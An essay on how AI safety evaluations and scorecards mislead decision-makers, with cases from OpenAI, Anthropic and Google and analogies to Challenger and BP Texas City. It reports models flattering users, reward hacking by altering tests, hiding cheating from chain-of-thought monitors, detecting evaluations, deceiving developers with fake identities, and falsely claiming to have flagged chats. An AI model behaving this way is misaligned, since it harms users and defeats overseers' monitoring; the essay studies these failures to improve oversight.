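The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired how the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme handled dissent. The programme's leaders encouraged minority opinions, and when nobody offered one, they believed management had to examine the question critically itself. At NASA, by contrast, dissenting opinions had trouble moving up the hierarchy, even though the agency had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns.

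Under the Navy's rule, an executive who saw "0 of 16" would have reason to ask how the agreement came about. Anthropic's staff could have answered in two sentences: "Five people first gave a different answer, and after we contacted them, four changed it and one never answered directly. The lowest answer we offered was 'under 50%'."

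## Risks that no reported test measures

Anthropic asked the 16 employees about the right risk, but a summary can also mislead when none of the reported tests measures a risk. Such a risk is called a coverage gap.

Coverage gaps are hard to notice because a scorecard lists only the tests that someone ran. If nobody ran a self-harm test, the scorecard has no self-harm row, so readers see no sign of a problem even if the model would have scored badly. Readers can't fix this by asking for error bars or breaking an average into its parts, because both require results from the missing test.

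OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from two new tests that filled a gap in the company's safety testing. One covers conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI ran both on the version of GPT-5 that had been ChatGPT's default model in August, before the tests existed. A score of 1 means that no answer broke OpenAI's rules. On the eleven older tests, the model's scores ranged from 0.653, for threatening harassment, to 0.933. It scored lower on both new tests, with 0.507 on emotional dependence and 0.273 on mental health.

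OpenAI built the new tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores don't show how often ordinary users got bad answers. OpenAI had mentioned in the original GPT-5 card that it was still working on better tests for emotional distress, so an attentive reader could have learned that there was a gap, but not how large it was.

Most gaps in a scorecard don't matter to the decision, but people inside a company often know about some that do. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, had tested how an OpenAI model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders around 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger said some of the later harm to users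 "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

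OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including one that rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update then went through four kinds of review:

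- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which mostly covered malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- Hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model felt slightly off.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users'. They seemed to like it.

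None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers. It released the update, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

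Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought the update, which employees called HH, was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. HH had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but the difference between them affects how much the decision-makers could have known.

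The version that OpenAI restored had problems too. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but CEO Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, including the restored version, were too sycophantic. OpenAI was only then adding a sycophancy test to its release process, so it had no established way to check how much better the restored version was.

### Could the good numbers answer the doubt?

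Suppose that after hearing from the testers, OpenAI's executives think there is a 30% chance that the update is too flattering. Suppose also that updates that are too flattering win A/B tests 90% of the time, because people enjoy flattery, and that other updates win 60% of the time. If the update wins, the chance that it is too flattering becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

These numbers are invented, but whenever flattery helps a model win an A/B test, a winning model is more likely to flatter people. The good A/B result should therefore have made the executives slightly more worried about flattery. Good results in maths and coding shouldn't have changed how worried they were, since a model can be good at both and still flatter people.

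Whether this was false closure depends on what the executives thought the numbers meant. The evidence had left a question open, and the answer mattered because OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The summary also seems to have ended the inquiry, since OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users, though commercial pressure may have contributed. The remaining condition, that the summary must not present the question as open, is harder to judge. The executives knew about the testers' doubts, and the closure was false if they thought the numbers had resolved those doubts. But if they understood that none of the numbers measured what the testers were worried about, they knowingly accepted a risk and judged it badly.

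The second explanation seems more likely. Looking back, OpenAI writes that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other tests, which suggests it hadn't seen the blind spot at the time. But it wrote this after it knew the outcome, so the statement isn't proof.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

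The best public evidence on this promise concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding it back because its researchers had raised concerns. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) says it did worse than its predecessor on two of these tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions.

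So bad behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, a real change from early 2025, when the company used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. But in this case the test scores agreed with the researchers' concerns. The promise is harder to keep when the scores are good but testers are still uneasy, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly blocked a launch in such a case. It may still have kept the promise, since it has little reason to announce that it dropped an update over a tester's unease. OpenAI could publish how often testers objected to models with good scores and what it did each time, which would show whether it did.

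### One message or a hundred

A scorecard can also miss a danger it has a row for, because the test doesn't resemble the conditions in which the harm occurs. Many safety tests send a model one message and grade one reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

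Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 first messages about self-harm. If that rate stays the same and the replies are independent, a conversation of 100 messages has about a 10% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. If the rate instead rises steadily to one in 50 by the hundredth message, the chance is about 65%. A test that uses only single messages would show a failure rate of 0.1% in both cases.

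OpenAI published its statement in the same month that the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued the company, alleging that it was responsible for his death. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. OpenAI has since reported that a court has coordinated several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

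Later tests have covered longer conversations. OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, The Decoder reported. But psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

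In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, but if the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update, because it can't exceed 100% now. These were deliberately difficult cases in which the risk became clear only gradually, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 95%. But anyone who had taken that figure to cover all long conversations would have been wrong.

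OpenAI also tested risks that build up over several separate conversations. A test of any one conversation would miss these, however long it was.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that workers restarting part of the refinery had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. When the liquid was 158 feet deep, the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited.

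BP's executives had been judging the refinery's safety mainly by its rate of personal injuries, which mostly come from slips, falls and similar accidents. Explosions have different causes, such as corrosion, faulty instruments and poor maintenance, which engineers call process safety problems. A refinery can therefore have fewer injuries while an explosion becomes more likely. In July 2004, Texas City's managers told a visiting executive that the injury rate was the "best ever". But the number of incidents in which material escaped from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

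The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007) notes that BP tracked some figures relevant to the danger but didn't understand or accept them. The coverage gap was in what BP reported upwards and acted on. Its safety assurance reports used only measures of personal safety, and its reports to senior executives and the board didn't mention three major accidents at the refinery.

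The evidence of false closure is stronger in BP's case than in OpenAI's. A BP vice-president responsible for refining safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. This is one person's account of a group decision, but it directly links the injury rates to the end of the executives' inquiry.

Documents from before the explosion also show that the question was open. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". According to a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

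BP's executives, like OpenAI's, had heard the doubts, since managers had shown them the survey's main findings in February. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that relying on injury rates, combined with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also blamed years of cost-cutting for BP's inaction.

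OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had much the same gap. It focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to the risk of rare disasters. An outside check adds little if it relies on the same measure the company uses.

### Ways to find gaps

In open-ended red teaming, people look for problems with a model without following a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's hands-on testing was a mild form of this, and the only part of the review that found a problem with HH. When outside testers tried a new voice mode in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, which such a list would probably not have revealed.

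The voice mode led OpenAI and MIT to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and study 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Still, frequent use had counted in HH's favour in the A/B test.

Red teamers usually have days or weeks, so they can easily miss harms that take months to develop.

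Reports from users can reveal harms that testers didn't think of. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied all the chats of a user named Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced (Fortune, 2025). He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

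Such reports often arrive after the harm and don't show how common it is. Some people never complain, because a person with a delusion may think the conversation is going wonderfully; the emails to Altman, for example, were enthusiastic.

Developers can turn incidents into new tests, but a model may then learn to avoid the tested behaviour without becoming safer overall. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra almost never showed several kinds of misbehaviour common in an earlier model. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thought this looked like "whack-a-mole". When the UK's AI Security Institute then simulated the events behind that summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and created fake identities to deceive its developers.

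Monitoring after release catches some of what earlier tests miss. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that developers mostly test models in controlled settings, which can't reproduce everything that happens in real use. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they concluded that there were still few validated monitoring methods and that companies share too little information about incidents.

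OpenAI noticed the problem with HH within two days, partly because users complained loudly. Less obvious harms took longer to find, partly because OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. After releasing GPT-5, the company checked a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

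Statistical methods can estimate how likely a new kind of failure is, but only if someone recognises the failure when it appears. The users in the A/B test saw HH's flattery, but they liked it and did not recognise it as a failure.

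## How an indicator loses its meaning with use

OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn a thumbs-up from users, then treated users' approval in the A/B test as evidence that the update was good. Approval is a reasonable sign of quality if the model hasn't been trained to win it, but after such training, high ratings are partly a result of the training itself.

Other safety measures can also start out sound and get worse while their readings still look reassuring. This can happen in three ways:

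- Reactivity: people or models change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, so the score can improve without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.
- Saturation: models score so high on a test that testers can't use it to tell them apart or rule anything out.
- A shifting baseline: people compare each result only with the one before, and accept in small steps a decline they would have rejected all at once.

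### What the rankings did to law schools

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the U.S. News ranking. They interviewed more than a hundred people, mainly law school administrators and teachers, and found two reasons why a ranking changes the schools it ranks.

A law school ranking can be self-fulfilling. Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of a school's score, but few of these people knew much about most of the schools, so they could easily fall back on last year's ranking. A school that dropped a few places could also lose strong applicants and drop further the next year. Rankings also put every school on one scale, a process called commensuration, which led applicants and university presidents to pay attention to differences too small to mean much.

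Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and into brochures for people who might fill in the surveys. Careers offices spent more time collecting employment figures from graduates. Some schools also gamed the formula, for example by giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs or by placing students with low test scores in part-time programmes. The ranking left out those programmes, so a school could raise its published test scores while teaching the same students.

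Interviews can't show how common these tricks were, and many of the people interviewed disliked the ranking. Some of the changes, such as more effort to find students jobs, may have helped them too. But an applicant who saw a school rise in the ranking couldn't tell whether the school had improved.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. Officials had found a stable relationship between the amount of money and the rest of the economy, but it broke down when they tried to use it to set policy. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort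 the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, when a school teaches only what is on the exam, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

A measure can lose its meaning without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 2%. It tests each version on 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. The average version will fail about 20 times, but the luckiest will typically fail only about 12 times. The developer then reports a failure rate of 1.2% for a model that fails 2% of the time. It could avoid this by retesting the chosen version on new prompts.

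### A penalty on written reasoning

AI models also adapt to how they are measured, because training rewards whatever raises the score. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that this reasoning often openly described plans to cheat. A second model that read the reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that could see only actions and outputs.

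The model's reasoning was a good indicator partly because nobody had penalised the model for what it wrote there. When the researchers started doing so, the model learned to hide its plans and continued to cheat.

Google later did something similar by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

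Suppose hacks became more common at the same rate as these signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, while anyone counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, mentions of hacking were roughly as frequent at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though this is still one small run. Google could see the problem because it also checked the finished work for signs of hacking. A company that monitored only the reasoning could have mistaken the result for success.

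Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Such a rule only partly protects the indicator. If staff retrain a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating and keep the first version that reveals none, they may still choose a model that cheats silently. Some models may also be able to control what they write without this kind of training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

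### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who looked only at these disclosures would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

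A model that suspects a situation is simulated doesn't always behave better. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

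They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust in that case, because the model may be behaving well only for the test. Averaging the good and bad results into one score would hide this difference.

### Tests that have become too easy

Many tests for dangerous abilities are easier than the dangerous task itself. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one. Failing such a test can rule out the danger, but once models pass it, the result no longer shows whether they can do the dangerous task, just as passing a written driving test doesn't show whether someone is ready to drive.

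In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that the model had saturated all of its current hacking tests. On one of them, Cybench, it solved close to 100% of the tasks, with a task counting as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model that succeeds only one time in ten on each attempt would solve

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

of such tasks. A model that succeeds nine times in ten would solve practically all of them, so the test could hardly distinguish the two. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. Its own informal testing had found abilities that those benchmarks didn't capture, including some it had expected to appear only later. Its policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so no verdict depended on these results.

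In an expert trial on biological weapons, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made errors serious enough to ruin the procedure. Anthropic therefore judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but called this rule-out less clear than it would like. Anthropic had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities would matter to them, partly because it couldn't access some information. It warned that a clear rule-out might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its current approach.

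A verdict can stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker. A developer can report that one model is "below the threshold" because it failed the tests, then report the same of the next model because staff still doubted its abilities after seeing it pass them, as happened with Anthropic's survey. Readers who compare only the verdicts won't notice the change.

The warning can also become familiar. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated a passage from the Opus 4.5 card that said confident rule-outs were becoming harder. Anthropic was right to repeat it, since the problem hadn't gone away. But readers who see the same warning with every release, and then see the release go ahead, may start to treat it as standard wording.

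Saturation is more welcome on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a perfect score is good news. Anthropic built harder versions of these tests because the old ones were nearing saturation, but Opus 4.6 already came close to a perfect score on the harder versions too.

A test can also become less reliable with age because its questions spread online and get into training data. Anthropic suspects that this inflated the model's score of 99.79% on a mathematics competition. On a test for dangerous knowledge, leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the side of caution. On a refusal test, a model might learn to refuse the published requests but still answer new ones.

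### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, and in the original design no hot gas was supposed to reach them.

On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of an O-ring in one of the boosters. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, investigated. They concluded that this much damage was acceptable because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a test, and the booster had a second ring behind the first. Similar damage on later flights was within what they had already accepted.

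In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past the first ring. After a flight that April, they found that gas had burned 0.171 inches into a first ring in another kind of joint, well beyond the 0.095 inches from the test, and had damaged the ring behind it. They blamed a bad seal that had gone undetected before launch, and changed the leak check. NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction before each flight.

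In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a repeated pattern she calls the normalisation of deviance: engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though many people assumed after the accident that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each decision made sense given the one before it, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it.

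The landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are still consistent with a disaster rate as high as about 12% per flight. Few of those flights had launched in cold weather, so they were even weaker evidence about a launch near freezing.

Revising an expectation is often just learning. If tests show that a worrying mark is harmless, engineers don't need to keep worrying about it. NASA's engineers did have tests, and Vaughan's account is persuasive partly because their reasoning was not stupid. But they revised their limits after seeing the damage, without a fully reliable explanation of its cause. A team that was learning could name in advance a result that would make it stop. When damage went beyond 0.095 inches, NASA's team found an explanation and the flights continued.

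### Which flights belonged on the chart?

The evening before the launch, because freezing weather was forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. The worst leak of soot had occurred at 53°F, but another had occurred at 75°F, so the link to cold seemed doubtful. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

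The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that a graph of only the damaged flights shows no clear effect of temperature. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

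(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300.

Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right idea but presented it badly, and that a single good chart of damage against temperature would have made the danger plain. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, rejected this in a 2002 article with Wade Robison and two others. They said the engineers didn't have all the temperature data Tufte's chart required, and that Tufte had confused air temperature with O-ring temperature. They also argued that the engineers had been worried about gas blowing past the rings, which is a different problem from the general damage on the chart.

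The reply makes it hard to blame the engineers for not drawing Tufte's chart that night. But the commission's point still holds that a review of incidents should include the uneventful cases too. Whatever chart they drew, the engineers would also have had to justify treating O-ring damage as unacceptable after NASA had accepted it for years.

### "No worse than the last model"

AI developers often compare a new model with the one before it. This is sensible in many ways. Millions of people may have used the earlier model for months, which can reveal more than laboratory tests, and a similar new model should share much of its record. The trouble comes when "no worse" allows a small decline and the next comparison starts from the declined model. If each release may be 10% worse than the last, the eighth release after the starting point can be

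1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

times as bad, although every single comparison found only a small change. Statisticians who work on drug trials call a similar problem biocreep, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last one approved.

Many developers wouldn't notice a 10% increase in the failure rate. Suppose the first model fails 1% of the time and the next 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a developer would need about 160,000 independent prompts for each model. Comparing the first model with the eighth release, which fails 2.14% of the time, would take only about 1,900 prompts for each. Keeping the original model as a reference therefore lets developers detect a slow decline with far fewer prompts.

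A constant failure rate can also hide a growing risk. If a new model misbehaves as often as the old one but is better at hacking, each failure can do more harm.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic makes both comparative and absolute claims. It says the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour is about as low as Opus 4.5's. It also says that the problems it found don't "rise to concerning levels" and that none affected its assessment of the release. One of these problems was that the model had become better at hiding sabotage, which the comparison of overall rates doesn't reflect. The card's introduction doesn't specify what level would be concerning, so the absolute standard there is vaguer than the comparison.

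The model's failure rate on plainly harmful requests was about 16% higher than its predecessor's. A single rise of that size may be noise, so it doesn't prove drift. Showing a trend would take a series of releases.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also reveal a decline that an absolute limit misses. Grok 4.1 stayed under xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, but was more dishonest than Grok 4. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests, and OpenAI didn't release it. For each important risk, a decision-maker therefore needs results for three models: the new one, its predecessor, and an older one used as the baseline for every release.

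Some developers already use a fixed reference point. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021, not from last year's chatbots. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It did this so that its compliance wouldn't depend on difficult judgements about whether each new model had crossed the threshold. That commitment didn't weaken as models improved, although Anthropic rewrote the policy around it within weeks of releasing Opus 4.6.

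### When checking becomes a ritual

Auditing grew hugely in Britain from the 1980s, in hospitals, universities and government as well as companies. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for checking it. A hospital might pass because it has a procedure for reviewing mistakes, whether or not patients are safer.

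Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. Staff may produce paperwork for the auditors while the real work continues unchanged, which makes the audit a ritual. Or they may shape their work around the audit and neglect whatever they can't document. In both cases the audit can give outsiders false comfort. After a scandal, people often demand more audits.

Safety checks at AI companies could also lose their meaning with use. An outside reviewer can confirm that a developer published a framework, ran the listed tests and sent the report to the right officer without learning whether the tests still measure anything. Such a review still has some value, because a company that skips its own procedure probably has more serious problems.

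A check can also lose some of its independence without anyone deciding it should. Anthropic, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. It disclosed this and saw no significant risk in this case, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. It also warned that staff may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand. If they do, the tests would still produce scores, but people would have less reason to trust them.

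Power's argument is broad and hard to test, because anyone can call a check they dislike a ritual. One practical question is whether the check ever changes a decision. If a company has run a review for thirty releases and never delayed or altered one because of it, either all thirty were fine or the review has little effect. The company could find out which by adding a known fault to the evidence and seeing whether the reviewers catch it.

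### Retiring a worn-out test

An obvious reply is that companies can replace an indicator that no longer works and keep measuring. OpenAI did this when it rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws to test Astra.

Replacing a measure works less well when someone has an incentive to beat the new one. *engines of anxiety* (2016), an article about Espeland and Sauder's later book on law schools, notes that U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened their rules on employment figures, so a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. Sauder didn't think this had scared the schools, and called the process "a continual game" in which people find ways around each improvement. U.S. News couldn't keep its published formula from the schools, but AI developers can keep some tests out of training and away from the staff who choose between versions of a model.

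Changing tests also interrupts the record of scores over time. A developer that switches tests at every release can't see a slow decline across eight releases, and its staff may end up comparing each model only with the previous one. The developer can fix this by running a few old models through each new test, as long as it has kept those models.

Someone still has to notice that a test needs replacing. Saturation is the easiest problem to spot because the scores are close to the maximum. Reactivity is harder, and Google found it only by comparing the model's reasoning with its finished work. A shifting baseline may not appear in any recent result, so staff have to check older results and any limit the company set before it got used to exceeding it.

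## Written safety arguments in place of scores

A score doesn't include the reasons for trusting it. When a test saturates, or a model learns to recognise it, the score can stay the same even though those reasons no longer hold. One remedy is to write the reasons down in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has used safety cases for decades. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms write one for each installation. AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about their models.

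### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. Its writers divide the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and give evidence for each one. They should also list the defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. If the claim is that a model won't sabotage its developer's work, one defeater would be a report that the model had already done so, and another would be a gap in the test records. The hardest kind to notice doesn't conflict with any of the evidence. For example, the records could be complete and show good behavior in every test, but the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

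Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model with a lot of access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic claims overall that this risk is "very low but not negligible". The table simplifies the argument and adds one possible defeater for each sub-claim.

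| Sub-claim | Some of the evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce a model with lasting dangerous goals | Wide use of Opus 4.5, a similar model, produced no warning signs | Opus 4.6 may differ in a way that matters |
| Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing | The model may have recognised the tests |
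| Opus 4.6 couldn't hide such goals from the tests | It is unreliable at complex tasks | Hiding a goal may not be a complex task |
| Opus 4.6 would find it very hard to do ambitious harm while monitored | It has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to carry out long plans | The monitors may miss something |

Anthropic doesn't think any of the first three sub-claims is enough alone. The second is worth very little without the third, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that the model has dangerous goals, that the tests would miss such goals 20% of the time, and that a model without them always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model has dangerous goals is

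(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

If the model hides its goals well enough that the tests would miss them 80% of the time, the probability that it has dangerous goals is about 4% after a clean result, and the tests have hardly helped. The sentence "our tests found no dangerous goals" is true in both cases, so someone who reads only that sentence can't tell which case applies. Reading the whole argument would show them that they need to ask about the third sub-claim.

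Readers of the written argument can also question some evidence that they wouldn't have seen behind a score. Anthropic wanted to check that its training tasks didn't reward a model for seeking power, so it had Opus 4.5 rate each task for this risk from 0 to 100. No task scored above 18, excluding a few for which the rating failed to run. Readers can see that an earlier Claude model supplied part of the case for a later one, and can decide how much that matters.

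Anthropic also limits its first sub-claim, warning that developers can't use a good record with earlier models to clear all future ones. The argument works here only because Opus 4.5 was similar to the new model, was not much less capable, and had been in wide use without significant warning signs. These conditions give some protection against a shifting baseline, because staff have to stop relying on the comparison when the conditions no longer hold.

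### What a Risk Report has to contain

Risk Reports are Anthropic's regular version of such an argument. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the public can use, as well as unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, if it determines that their risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model. A full report must include:

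- The threat models, which are the specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and how Anthropic chose them.
- The evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and about how well the safeguards work.
- The absolute risk from each threat that remains after the safeguards, and an overall assessment.
- Whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why.
- Any notable differences between what Anthropic did and what its last report described, even temporary ones, and any goals it missed on its public safety roadmap.

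The word "absolute" matters because any developer can argue that its model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. Anthropic may still make this argument, but it has promised to acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

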